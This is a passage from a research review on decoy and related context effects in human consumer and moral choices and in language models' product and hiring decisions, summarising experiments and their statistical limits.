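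The new experiment is the best evidence that the effect is real and not a product of selective publication, at least for products described by two amounts. It also suggests that the early figures were too high. The researchers reused paper towels and highlighters from an earlier study because they had worked well there, with relative shares of 82% and 80%. In the new experiment, the pooled relative share for these two products was about 64%. It was about 58% for apartments, laptops and cars, for which the researchers made up new values.

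Numerical descriptions don't always produce a decoy effect. Hasan and colleagues mention experiments by Liu and Trueblood (2023), in which people chose between tasks that differed in difficulty and length. The descriptions were numerical and the layouts similar, but the result was a weak repulsion effect. The scale may be one reason. If both attributes run from 0 to 10, people can add them up or compare one with the other, and may spend less time comparing the target with the decoy on each attribute. A 2024 study by Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood found that comparing one attribute with the other weakens the decoy effect. The newly invented products in the registered report used such a scale, which may partly explain their smaller effect. The care plans, with points for autonomy and health, also use one.

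### Actual purchases

Most participants in these experiments did not pay for what they chose or take it home. Evidence from markets would show whether decoys still matter when people spend their own money and choose among many products instead of three. Spektor and colleagues count Wu and Cosguner's 2020 study of market behaviour among the demonstrations of the effect. Rath and colleagues say that decoys can influence what consumers choose, citing a study of wine purchase records by Devine and colleagues (2025).

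In purchase records, unlike in experiments, the options may depend on demand, because shops may stock more wines like the ones that already sell well. A popular bottle would then be sold alongside more similar but inferior wines, even if those wines did nothing for its sales. Only a comparison that varies the options independently of demand, ideally at random, can rule this out.

### The compromise effect

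Most of the research and most of the controversy have been about the decoy effect. Both critical papers from 2014 were about decoys, so their negative results don't count directly against the compromise effect, though they may bear on it indirectly. Hasan and colleagues cite two studies, from 2014 and 2015, in which the decoy and compromise effects tended to occur together, while the similarity effect tended to be weaker where the other two were strong. If the decoy and compromise effects share a cause, conditions that weaken one could weaken the other.

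The television experiment by Frederick and colleagues provides a hint of this. The added television cost $339 and had a picture rating of 3.5, the target cost $350 and was rated 5.5, and the competitor cost $503 and was rated 8.0. The added set was slightly cheaper than the target, so the target did not strictly dominate it and became the middle option on both price and quality. The target's rise from 33% to 57% could therefore be partly a compromise effect, which would also have vanished with photographs. But hardly anyone chose the added set, which suggests that people treated it as a decoy and not as a serious low-end option.

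Chang and Liu (2008) found that the strength of the compromise effect also depended on how they arranged the options and attributes, even though they described the options in numbers. The camera experiment and Simonson's tests with unavailable batteries remain good evidence that the effect exists. They are weaker evidence of how large it would be across many products, and most of the large replications described here used a dominated option instead of testing for compromise.

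### When a decoy is likely to work

*Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* (Rath and Marupudi, 2025) describes a consensus that the decoy effect is robust when options are presented as numbers and inconsistent when people have to judge them by eye. Together, the studies since 2014 indicate that the effect also depends on a few other conditions.

- The chooser is close to undecided between the target and the competitor.
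- The attributes are amounts, given as numbers or easy to see, and each has an agreed better direction.
- The target clearly beats the decoy, and the competitor does not beat it as clearly.
- The decoy is worse than the target without being disgusting or ridiculous.

The effect is also stronger when the target and decoy are next to each other, but in the registered report it did not depend on this.

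Prompts for language models often meet the second condition, because text can state a price, a test score or a number of years exactly. But a value dilemma usually describes its options only in words. In the replication by Frederick and colleagues, the decoy effect disappeared when options were described in words without ratings, and in Yang and Lynn's experiments, verbal descriptions substantially reduced it. A model that ignores a decoy in a verbal dilemma may therefore be doing what most people would do. To find out whether the model is less susceptible than people, researchers would need to test both on the same sets of options, including some with numbers.

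## How people respond to extra options in moral dilemmas

Extra options can change moral judgments as well as purchases, but the best-known experiments on this did not use decoys. They start from versions of the trolley problem that offer only two options. In each, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, a bystander can throw a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of throwing the switch and disapprove of pushing the man, although both actions kill one person to save five. Psychologists often take disapproval of pushing as a sign that someone puts a rule against harming people above saving more lives.

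### Pushing, switching and doing nothing

Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011), in *Trolley problems in context*, offered both interventions on the same menu. They asked 168 students to rate their approval of each option from −3 to +3, with no zero. Pushing always killed one person, and doing nothing always let five die. Using the switch killed two or four, so no option was better than another in every way. Each student saw one of five menus. The table gives the percentage who approved of each option.

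| Menu | Students | Pushing | Switch | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or do nothing | 43 | 26% | | 58% |
| Switch (two die) or do nothing | 42 | | 79% | 43% |
| Switch (four die) or do nothing | 19 | | 68% | 63% |
| Push, switch (two die) or do nothing | 43 | 12% | 23% | 74% |
| Push, switch (four die) or do nothing | 21 | 38% | 38% | 33% |

The last two menus differ only in how many people the switch kills. Students strongly preferred doing nothing to pushing when the switch killed two people, but approved of both options about equally when it killed four. Shallow and colleagues interpret this as a similarity effect. A switch that kills two is close to pushing in number of deaths, and a switch that kills four is close to doing nothing. In each case, adding the switch lowered approval of the option it resembled.

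The researchers knew of no theory of moral judgment that predicted this result. If people follow a strict rule against pushing, they should rate it equally badly on every menu. If a longer menu draws attention to the number of deaths, pushing should gain approval on both three-option menus. A compromise effect would have raised approval of the switch, which lies between the other two options, but its approval fell sharply on both menus.

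The result only loosely resembles the consumer similarity effect. Every student rated every option, so adding the switch could not draw choices away from pushing. Students must have judged pushing itself more harshly. The result also does not directly test IIA or regularity, which concern choices rather than ratings.

The evidence is also weak. Two of the groups had only about 20 students. Approval of pushing and approval of doing nothing each differed between the two three-option menus (p = 0.02 for both). But Shallow and colleagues report a one-tailed p-value of 0.026 for the menu's overall effect on the gap in approval between pushing and doing nothing, and the two-tailed value is twice that, about 0.05.

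Shallow and colleagues also mention a 2010 experiment by Huebner and Hauser that did use choices. Fewer people diverted the trolley when there was a second side track identical to the first, also with one person on it. More people therefore chose to do nothing when an option was added, which violates regularity.

### Unger's extra tracks

The philosopher Peter Unger suggested in 1996 that people's reluctance to sacrifice someone in cases like the footbridge is an error, and that it would disappear if they were also offered other ways to save the group. In his example, a trolley will kill six people unless someone uses a remote control to send a heavy man on roller skates into its path. Unger expected most people to reject this. He then added two other ways to save the six, one that kills three people and one that kills two. He claimed that people would then prefer sacrificing the skater to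 doing nothing.

Wiegmann and Meyer (2015), in *When killing the heavy man seems right*, tested this claim online. With Unger's wording, 83% of people sacrificed the skater even when the only alternative was to do nothing, so there was little reluctance for extra options to overcome. With four options, 75% sacrificed him and 7.5% did nothing. Among people who chose one of the two original options, the share who sacrificed him rose from 83% to 91%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Wiegmann and Meyer suspected that Unger's text, which lists the number of lives saved and lost under each option, had encouraged people to choose based on those numbers.

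The second experiment used a new scenario. A train is about to kill nine railway workers, and an employee named Carl can either do nothing or stop it by pushing a heavy worker off a bridge. A longer menu added four options that would stop or divert the train but kill two, three, four or five people. The last column of the table shows the prediction from IIA, given how many people chose the new options.

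| Option | Two-option menu | Six-option menu | Six-option menu if IIA held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push (one dies) | 56% | 52% | 39% |
| Do nothing (nine die) | 44% | 17% | 31% |
| The four other interventions | | 30% | 30% |

Almost all of the new options' share came from doing nothing. Among people who chose one of the original two options, the share who chose pushing rose from 56% to 75% (p = 0.02). This violates IIA but not regularity, because pushing and doing nothing both fell as a share of all choices.

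The experiment does not show that anyone changed their mind about pushing. Suppose 30% of people think pushing is wrong but would accept one of the other interventions. They do nothing when given two options but throw a switch when given six. If everyone else gives the same answer to both menus, pushing stays at 56% while doing nothing falls from 44% to 14%. Among people who choose one of those two options, the share who push then rises from 56% to 80%, although nobody's ranking has changed. The paper's subtitle describes adding options as "making people utilitarian", but the results could simply reflect that people who refuse to push will save lives in another way if they can.

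In Wiegmann and Meyer's third experiment, 169 people answered both dilemmas, in one of two orders. The two-option question was now whether Carl should push, yes or no, with pushing described as the only way to save the nine workers. Among people who saw this question first, 29% said yes, while 71% of those who saw the six-option menu first chose pushing. Such a rise would clearly break regularity, and people with fixed rankings could not produce it.

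But the two questions differed in wording as well as in the number of options. When participants in the second experiment were shown the two options and asked which one Carl should choose, 56% chose pushing. Of the people in both experiments who saw the six-option menu first, 62% chose pushing. This difference is well within what chance could produce, so the experiments give no good evidence against regularity when the wording is the same.

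The order of the dilemmas also affected people's answers. After seeing the six-option menu, 74% of people said yes to pushing in the two-option dilemma, compared with 29% of those who saw the two-option dilemma first. Both groups answered the same question in the same words, so the earlier dilemma must have changed many answers. The extra options may not explain the whole difference, because some people may have repeated an answer that the wording of the first question had encouraged. Researchers could test this by first showing another group the two options as a list.

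Wiegmann and Meyer offer several explanations for the effect of extra options. Numbers of deaths are easier to compare than ways of causing them, and a complicated set of options may encourage people to calculate. People may also look for a choice they can justify. When five of the six options are interventions, doing nothing may look hard to defend, and the intervention that kills the fewest people is the easiest to defend. This last explanation resembles Simonson's account of consumer choice, but it does not require any option to dominate another.

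A follow-up by Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, tested moral philosophers as well as laypeople. Extra options raised the ratings for pushing, and philosophers were just as susceptible as laypeople. Participants rated pushing itself, so the increase cannot come merely from opponents of pushing who found another way to save lives. In the earlier student experiment, however, adding a switch that killed two people lowered approval of pushing, so extra options do not always favour the choice that saves the most lives.

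Expertise did little to protect people from the decoy effect, though the evidence is weak. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested philosophers and laypeople for five well-known biases, using one moral scenario per bias. The decoy effect was statistically significant in both groups, but only on a one-sided test.

### Decoys for rescue plans, prisoners and boots

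The closest human counterpart to a decoy test on a language model is *Ethical choice reversals* (Hao and Lewis, 2024). Hao and Lewis first asked 51 students to choose between rescue plans for a town hit by a hurricane. They copied the numbers from Douglas Wedell's 1991 experiment on gambles and replaced dollars with lives.

| Plan | Chance of success | People saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25 |
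| B | 30% | 33 |
| Decoy for A | 40% | 22 |
| Decoy for B | 25% | 33 |

A saves 10 people on average and B saves 9.9, so the choice is mainly between a better chance of success and a larger group. Each student chose between A and B twice, once with each decoy. The design tests IIA but not regularity, because students never chose between A and B without a decoy.

Most students chose the same plan both times. Hao and Lewis concentrated on those who switched. Some chose the target on both menus, as a decoy effect predicts, and others chose the competitor on both. If T is the number of pairs with target switches and C the number with competitor switches, their measure is:

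T / (T + C)

A result of 50% means that moving the decoy had no systematic effect. The result was 84% for decoys that were worse than the target on one attribute and 76% for decoys worse on both. Decoys that were worse than both A and B, which should help neither, gave 33%, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out 50%. When another 150 students chose between the original gambles, the first two kinds of decoy gave 66% and 57%, respectively.

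Two larger online experiments used a wider range of dilemmas, many of which described at least one attribute in words. The table shows the share of switches that favoured the target when the decoy was worse on one attribute.

| Choice | Conflict | Experiment 2 (475 people) | Experiment 3 (456 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle for medical supplies | speed or low pollution | 68% | 89% |
| Pedestrian to hit in an unavoidable crash | less severe or less likely injury | 79% | 62% |
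| Rescue plan | more people or a better chance | 59% | 70% |
| Prisoner to release | better motive or lower risk of reoffending | 63% | 54% |
| Prisoner to release | better motive or older victim | 54% | 61% |
| Laptop | low price or well-treated workers | 43% | 93% |
| Boots | low price or well-treated workers | 24% | 82% |

Boots showed a repulsion effect in the second experiment, since most people who switched moved away from the target. Hao and Lewis noticed that people had strongly preferred one option in both shopping dilemmas, and suspected that the prices were too similar to matter. They made the price differences larger in the third experiment, and both dilemmas then produced strong decoy effects. This fits the condition that people must be nearly undecided for a decoy to work, although a strong preference explains a missing decoy effect better than the reversed effect seen for boots.

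These experiments show that decoys can work when one attribute is described in words. "Pay the workers fairly" has no number, but nearly everyone ranks it above "pay the workers poorly". That may be why the effect occurred here but disappeared in some of the consumer experiments that used words.

The percentages in the table make the effect look larger than it was because they leave out everyone who chose the same option twice. In the third experiment, 78% of answer pairs were consistent, 10% were target switches and 5% were competitor switches. Target switches were therefore about 67% of all switches, the percentage used in the table, but moving the decoy changed an option's share by only about 5 percentage points (10% minus 5%). Averaged over the two menus, the target's relative share was about 53%. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 54% for decoys worse on one attribute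 and 50% for decoys worse on both. Hasan and colleagues found about 60% in their large experiment on consumer products.

Memory may explain part of this gap. In both experiments, the effect appeared in the overall choice shares only the first time people saw each dilemma. When they saw it again with the decoy moved, many probably remembered their earlier answer. If the second answers showed no shift, the first answers would show about twice the average shift, or a relative share of 55% to 57% for decoys that were worse on one attribute. First answers are also the better comparison for a language model that receives each question in a new conversation.

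The third experiment also tested whether knowing about dominance changes the effect. Before starting, half the participants read an explanation of dominating and dominated options and learned that some questions would contain them. This made no difference, although pointing out dominance might have strengthened the effect if people use it as a reason for their choice. But the participants then answered 48 questions, and Hao and Lewis acknowledge that the explanation may not have made much impression on them.

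People also disagreed about which options were dominated. In one dilemma, they had to choose which of three prisoners to release. The first had robbed a middle-aged person to help a friend's sick pet, the second had robbed a child to help his own sick child, and the third had robbed a child to help a sick parent. The third prisoner was meant as the decoy for the second. But for someone who thinks a sick parent is a better excuse than a sick child, the third dominates the second, and the second becomes the decoy. Hao and Lewis simulated choices using the rankings of 57 students and found that these disagreements accounted for part of the variation between dilemmas.

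Some of the paper's figures conflict. According to the text, the control decoys in the first moral experiment produced the fewest target switches, but an appendix lists target switches in 19 of 109 pairs with control decoys (17%) and 50 of 391 pairs with real decoys (13%). A table that pools the second and third experiments gives 51% to 57% for the four unchanged dilemmas with decoys that were worse on one attribute. All four values are lower than those from either experiment alone, which is impossible for a pooled percentage. The estimates in the text, 65% to 73%, are consistent with the separate results. The evidence that the effect exists does not depend on the pooled table, but finding its exact size would require recalculating it from the published data.

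### Options that divide the loss

All these dilemmas force people to choose between separate options. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, let participants divide the loss between two groups. In their dilemma, one country is certain to win a war and can end it sooner by bombing the other country's civilians. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, while sacrificing 4 million civilians would save almost all of them. The country can also sacrifice fewer civilians, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed.

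Each of 1,745 people judged 21 versions of this dilemma under two sets of background facts. Of them, 71% chose an intermediate solution at least once. Those people chose one 58% of the time when it was available, too often for most of these choices to be mistakes. These solutions are compromise alternatives, but the experiment did not test for a compromise effect.

The results show that offering only two options can hide how people weigh lives. Someone who refuses to bomb any civilians when the only alternative is to sacrifice 4 million of them might accept a smaller number to save some of the soldiers. Accepting that compromise would show that the person weighs civilians' lives against soldiers' lives, even though the earlier refusal suggests an absolute rule.

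Guzmán and colleagues also checked whether people's answers were consistent across menus. Someone who chooses solution x when y is available should not later choose y in a way that implies y is better than x. The check also covers contradictions that arise through chains of choices. With the original facts, 71% of all participants and 59% of those who chose intermediate solutions never contradicted themselves. Simulated participants who answered at random contradicted themselves a median of 61 times.

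This is evidence that many people apply a stable tradeoff to different menus, but it does not conflict with the decoy results. None of the menus contained a dominated option, since in every option that spared more civilians, more soldiers died. A person who answered all 21 versions consistently could still be influenced by a decoy if one were added.

The intermediate answers also bear on a dispute about moral psychology. Joshua Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested that an emotional prohibition on harming people works as an absolute demand that cannot be traded against other values. Guzmán and colleagues argued that such a prohibition would leave no room for compromise. Greene replied that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) responded in *Reply to Greene* that the theory still cannot explain why the compromises are so consistent.

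### When a different menu justifies a different choice

People answering the war dilemma also gave civilians' lives more weight if the soldiers had volunteered, and less if the civilians had supported the war. Few would call this inconsistent, because consent matters morally. Some philosophers argue that a change in the available options can also be a good reason to choose differently.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that the menu can change what an act means. A polite guest leaves the last apple in a basket for others, but takes one if there are two. Like the diner who never orders the most expensive dish, the guest breaks regularity while following a fixed rule. In another of Sen's examples, the menu provides information about the person offering it. Someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but not if the acquaintance offered a choice between tea and cocaine.

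One reply is that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options, so the guest hasn't violated IIA. This is reasonable as long as a guest could care about the difference. If every change of menu counted as a change in the options, no pattern of choices could be inconsistent.

Sen's argument could explain Huebner and Hauser's result. With one side track, the bystander only has to decide whether to divert the trolley, but with two, the bystander must also choose which of two strangers will die, and may reasonably be unwilling to. The argument does not help explain choices between Hao and Lewis's rescue plans, because adding a plan with a 40% chance of saving 22 people does not change what it means to choose a 40% chance of saving 25. It is less clear whether the argument applies to the laptop dilemma, because the buyer might learn something from a decoy about what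 it costs to pay workers decently.

The philosopher Frances Kamm identified a different reason, which she calls secondary permissibility. Pummer (2022), in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, gives the example of a trolley about to kill five strangers. If the only way to save them is to turn the trolley so that it kills a bystander, most people find this permissible. If the only way is to hurl the bystander at the trolley, leaving the bystander paralysed, most people find it impermissible, because it uses the bystander as a means. But when both are possible, hurling seems permissible and turning does not, because hurling does less harm to the same person.

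Philosophers disagree about why the extra option can make hurling permissible. Peter Graham's explanation, as Pummer presents it, is that hurling normally does too much harm for the good it achieves, given that it uses someone as a means. That objection no longer applies when another acceptable way to achieve the same good would harm the same person more. Pummer bases the permission on a limited kind of consent, since a bystander can refuse to be harmed at all and still prefer being hurled to being run over. Graham (2023) criticises this account in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*

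On either explanation, the principle does not justify the effect Unger predicted. In Wiegmann and Meyer's six-option dilemma, the heavy worker on the bridge is safe unless Carl pushes him, so pushing does not spare him a greater harm and he has no reason to prefer it. The principle could apply only if one of the other interventions would harm him more than pushing would. A utilitarian can still defend the six-option answers by arguing that people were wrong to reject pushing when they had fewer options. Wiegmann and Meyer note that the experiment cannot show which set of options leads to better judgments.

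Shallow and colleagues describe a third case, from John Mikhail. A bystander can send a trolley onto either of two side tracks, one with a person on it and the other empty. Diverting the trolley onto the person is permissible when that is the only way to save the five, but plainly wrong when the empty track is available. Whether an option is permissible therefore depends on which other options are available, although the ranking of the options stays the same. The empty track is best, killing one person is worse, and letting five die is worst.

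The same reasoning does not seem to explain why students approved less of the switch once pushing was also possible. If they had turned against the switch because pushing would kill fewer people, approval should have dropped more for the switch that killed four, where pushing would have spared three people instead of one. It dropped less, by 30 percentage points compared with 56, although the groups that saw this switch were small. Few students approved of pushing, so most can't have rejected the switch because they considered pushing an acceptable alternative.

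Comparing the number of lives at stake can justify only part of the students' responses. Pushing saves one more life than a switch that kills two, but three more than a switch that kills four, so it is sensible to approve of pushing less when the switch kills two. By the same reasoning, students should also have approved less of doing nothing in that case, because it leads to three more deaths than the switch, rather than one more, but they approved of it much more.

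A purely dominated decoy rarely provides reasons like these. Mikhail's case depends on adding an option that is better than the original ones, while a decoy is worse than its target. Kamm's principle requires an added option that would be permissible on its own even though the target would not. Such an option must be morally better than the target in some way, because otherwise the target would be permissible whenever the added option was. For example, turning the trolley is better than hurling because it does not use the bystander as a means.

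Sen's reasons can occasionally apply to a decoy. If the host adds a bruised apple to the basket, the guest can take the good one without taking the last apple, even though nobody wants the bruised one. But the decoy matters here because the guest cares about what is left for others, which is an additional attribute of the choice. Hao and Lewis's rescue plans have no comparable attribute.

Hao and Lewis defend decoy effects in another way. They favour a theory by Howes and colleagues (2016) in which people cannot calculate exactly how good each option is, so they combine a rough estimate of its overall value with rough comparisons on each attribute and choose whatever looks best. Someone who makes the best use of this imperfect information will show a decoy effect. In support, Hao and Lewis report that students with more target switches chose gambles with a higher average payoff. But A and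 B were worth almost the same, so students lowered their average payoff mainly by choosing decoys. A pair in which a student chose a decoy also could not count as a target switch, so the measure itself creates some of the link between switching and higher payoffs. The students who chose between rescue plans showed no such link, possibly because nearly all of them did about as well as they could.

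Even if the theory is right, a decoy effect shows only that people were unsure which option was better. Someone who prefers plan A beside one decoy and plan B beside the other may be using limited information well, but neither choice alone shows whether they value a better chance of success over saving a larger group.

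## Product choices by language models before and after instruction tuning

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of decoys on language models. They wrote thousands of questions about which frying pan, phone, car or house to choose, with each option described by a price and a quality rating, as in the first consumer experiments. They concluded that training models to follow instructions makes them more biased, but their results for decoys support a weaker conclusion.

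### A third phone

In one example, the control prompt lists a phone at $130 with a quality rating of 40 and another at $350 with a rating of 60. The decoy prompt adds a phone at $438 that is also rated 60. The $350 phone dominates this decoy, but the $130 phone does not. Other decoys had a lower rating than their target, or a lower rating and a higher price. The researchers took prices from American shops' websites. They used four wordings and every possible order of the options, which gave 432 control prompts and 5,184 decoy prompts.

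The researchers compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Instruction tuning trains a base model further on examples of requests and suitable answers. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The researchers also tested GPT-4 but could not compare it with its base version, which OpenAI has not released. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are not a guide to the models people use in 2026.

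The bias score is the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it. If a model chooses the target in 70% of control prompts and 90% of decoy prompts, it scores 0.20. These are absolute shares, so a positive score violates regularity. The table gives the scores from the version published in 2024.

| Model | Training | Score, expensive target | Score, cheaper target | Target's average share with a decoy |
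|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | base | −0.15 | −0.17 | 34% |
| text-davinci-002 | instructions | −0.13 | −0.08 | 40% |
| text-davinci-003 | instructions, human feedback | −0.02 | 0.08 | 53% |
| T5 | base | 0.02 | −0.15 | 44% |
| Flan-T5 | instructions | −0.18 | 0.20 | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | base | 0.03 | −0.05 | 49% |
| Mistral-Instruct | instructions | 0.24 | −0.03 | 61% |
| GPT-4 | human feedback | 0.38 | 0.05 | 72% |

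The last column follows from the two scores if both use the same control prompts. With only two products, the shares of the cheaper and the more expensive product add up to 100%, so they average 50%. Adding the average of the two scores to that 50% gives the target's average share when a decoy is present.

### Could the base models have shown an effect?

A score of zero means "no effect" only if the model uses the content of the options and never picks the decoy. A model that ignores the content will choose the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, for a score of about −0.17. DaVinci scored −0.15 and −0.17, and Itzhak and colleagues report that it almost always chose the last option, so these scores are not evidence of how it responds to decoys.

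If tuning only taught such a model to read the options and reject the decoy, its score would rise from −0.17 to zero, and the target's average share would rise from 33% to 50%. That would explain most of the difference between DaVinci (34%) and text-davinci-003 (53%). OpenAI also hasn't published enough about these models to rule out other differences between them.

Flan-T5's results are harder to interpret. Without a decoy, it chose the more expensive product nearly every time, so a decoy could hardly have raised that product's share. When the decoy cost even more, the model sometimes chose the decoy instead. When the decoy favoured the cheaper product, that product's share rose by 20 percentage points. This increase looks like a real decoy effect, although the model also sometimes chose an option that was plainly worse than another on the list.

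The best evidence that tuning matters comes from Mistral. The base model averaged 49%, well above what a model that ignored the options would produce, and the tuned version reached 61%. But the gain came entirely from expensive targets and was statistically significant for only some products. Mistral-Instruct's decoy scores also fell as the researchers added unrelated example questions to the prompt. The base model may still have chosen carelessly despite its 49% average, and careless choices of the decoy could have hidden a real shift toward the target. Counting how often each base model chose the decoy would help settle this, as would offering only the decoy and its target.

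The researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently. For base models, they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, after correcting for how likely each answer was regardless of the question. For tuned models, they read the answer the model wrote. They report that applying the probability correction to tuned models in a small check gave similar results.

GPT-4 showed the largest effect. It sometimes declined to choose, so the researchers first showed it an unrelated example, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. Its average gain of about 22 points is more than twice the 9 points that Huber and colleagues found in students. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers recorded only GPT-4's most likely answer to each question.

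Only three of the eight scores for the tuned models other than GPT-4 were positive. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), which models markets where AI agents shop for people, nevertheless cites the study as a demonstration of the decoy effect in instruction-tuned models, in line with human shifts of 20–30%. The large registered report on people found a shift smaller than 20–30%.

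### What tuning adds

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction datasets of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, to find out where biases come from. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, they report training each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and measuring 32 biases, which did not include the decoy effect.

Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models tuned on the same data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Tuning therefore seems mostly to bring out or adjust tendencies that a model already has. If the same is true of decoys, a base model could already be susceptible to them but answer too poorly to show it.

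The experiment also suggests that small differences between a base model and a single tuned version of it may be unreliable. When the researchers tuned OLMo on the same data with three random seeds, its scores for status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. The decoy study had only one tuned version of each model at each stage of training, so some of its differences could come from randomness in training.

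Tuning data might also contain textbook decoy questions. The decoy study suggests that similar questions and answers in the tuning data could be responsible for the effect, and warns that descriptions of well-known biases may have leaked into training data. It does not report a search for them. Anyone can search Flan-T5's tuning data, which is public, but not OpenAI's. Finding decoy questions there would not show that they caused the effect. To test that, researchers would have to remove the questions and tune the model again.

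### Later tests disagree

*A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models for similarity, decoy, repulsion and compromise effects, and found all four. The menu of options also affected the models' answers when they were asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons, which is closer to how people use chatbots. The abstract does not give effect sizes or name the models. Finding both decoy and repulsion effects is informative only if one can predict which menus will produce each effect.

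A preregistered experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared 501 people with their "digital twins". Each twin was a language model given one person's answers to a large survey and instructed to choose as that person would. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, with newly written descriptions that the models could not have seen in training. The table shows the estimated shift toward the target on a log-odds scale, where zero means no shift.

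| Effect | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 0.18 (p = 0.01) | −0.24 (p = 0.10) |
| Compromise | 0.06 (p = 0.38) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

People showed a decoy effect, but the twins did not. However, the twins chose the target far more often than people did overall, so a decoy may not have been able to increase that share much. The negative compromise result is also ambiguous because it is based on the target's absolute share, which adding an extreme option can lower even when there is a compromise effect.

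Other results are mixed. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025), a language model judged a group of drivers' routes each day, and a formula turned its judgments into traffic shares. Adding an inferior toll road shifted traffic toward the original toll road. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Bösch found the decoy effect in agents that operate websites, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have shown it in hiring choices. But in a classification task, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) rejected the prediction that an added option would help the one it resembled.

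### Imitation or comparison

A model that shows a decoy effect may be imitating human choices, or psychologists' descriptions of them, from its training text. Or it may compare options in a way that produces the effect even when the set of options is unlike any in that text. It may have learned this way of comparing from human writing too, but it would not need to recognise the question as a decoy problem.

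Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, showed how readily models copy reported human behaviour. They gave GPT-4o the abstract of a paper on loss aversion, then asked it to accept or reject gambles. When the paper reported that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, GPT-4o weighed them 1.79 times as heavily. When the reported ratio was 1.07, GPT-4o's was 1.04. The model copied the behaviour even though the papers described loss aversion as a bias. However, the prompt told it to use only the information provided, so it was partly following instructions. This result also does not prove that a model's usual choices are copied from its training text.

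The digital twins provide a more natural example. When they answered a well-known organ donation question in its original words, 88% chose to be donors if that was the default, compared with 61% of people. The default had a large effect on the twins but no significant effect on people. On a modified question about green energy, the default clearly affected people but not the twins. The paper suggests that the organ donation question was more common in the training data. Imitation could also explain why models showed a decoy effect on textbook-like lists of prices and ratings but not on the new products shown to the twins. Another possible reason is that the twins strongly preferred the target.

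Some of the early results fit imitation less well. A model that had learned only that decoys help their targets should favour both cheap and expensive targets, but GPT-4 scored 0.38 for expensive targets and 0.05 for cheap ones. When text-davinci-003 chose between houses, the effect on cheaper targets also grew with the price gap between the original two options, as if the model were responding to the numbers. Neither result is decisive, because the models' preferences without a decoy may also have differed.

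Models can also respond to a cue as people do without the same change in how they weigh price and quality. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard product and a premium one. Cues such as describing the purchase as a treat moved every model toward the premium product, as they do people. The researchers tested a theory that such cues work by making people care more about quality and less about price. Among the ten models whose answer probabilities were available, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. The experiment never added a third option, so it didn't test whether these newer models respond to decoys.

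Training copies of a small model on different text would be the most direct way to test whether the decoy effect comes from imitating text about it or from comparing the options. One copy would learn from the full collection, and a second from the same collection without any descriptions of decoy experiments or their results. The effect would have come from imitation if it disappeared in the second copy, and from comparing the options if it survived at full strength. A third copy could learn from text altered to report that decoys drive people away from the target. If its choices reversed, that would be strong evidence of imitation.

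Researchers can run a cheaper test on finished models by keeping the numbers from a familiar beer menu, replacing price and quality with invented attributes, and stating whether higher or lower is better for each. The effect should fade if it depends on recognising the menu and remain if it comes from comparing the numbers. The decoys should be worse than the target on both attributes. If a decoy matches the target on one, as with the two phones rated 60, the prompt repeats that number, and a model might favour the target only because of the repetition.

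The two explanations also predict different results in value tests. If models only imitate, a decoy plan for a heart patient may have no effect, because the question does not look like a marketing experiment. If models compare the options each time, the effect could appear in any dilemma where the model treats one option as clearly worse than another.

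## Hiring decisions with an inferior extra candidate

A weaker third applicant can change which of two job candidates a language model picks. Valkanova and Yordanov found this when they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters (*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, 2024). Scott Highhouse reported in 1996 that decoys also affect human recruiters, and a 1999 study found the effect even when people judged candidates from videos without any numbers.

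Decoys can reach a shortlist by accident, for example when software retrieves someone's old CV along with the current one. An applicant could also plant a weaker CV on purpose.

### Three nurses

In one prompt, the model has to hire a nurse. The job requires experience in clinical decision-making and patient care, which the prompt describes as equally important. The control menu lists only the first two candidates below, and the decoy menu lists all three.

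| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The target dominates the decoy because it has one more year of each kind of experience. The competitor has two fewer years of patient care experience than the decoy, so it doesn't dominate the decoy. All three candidates have work permits, and the model must reply with a single letter.

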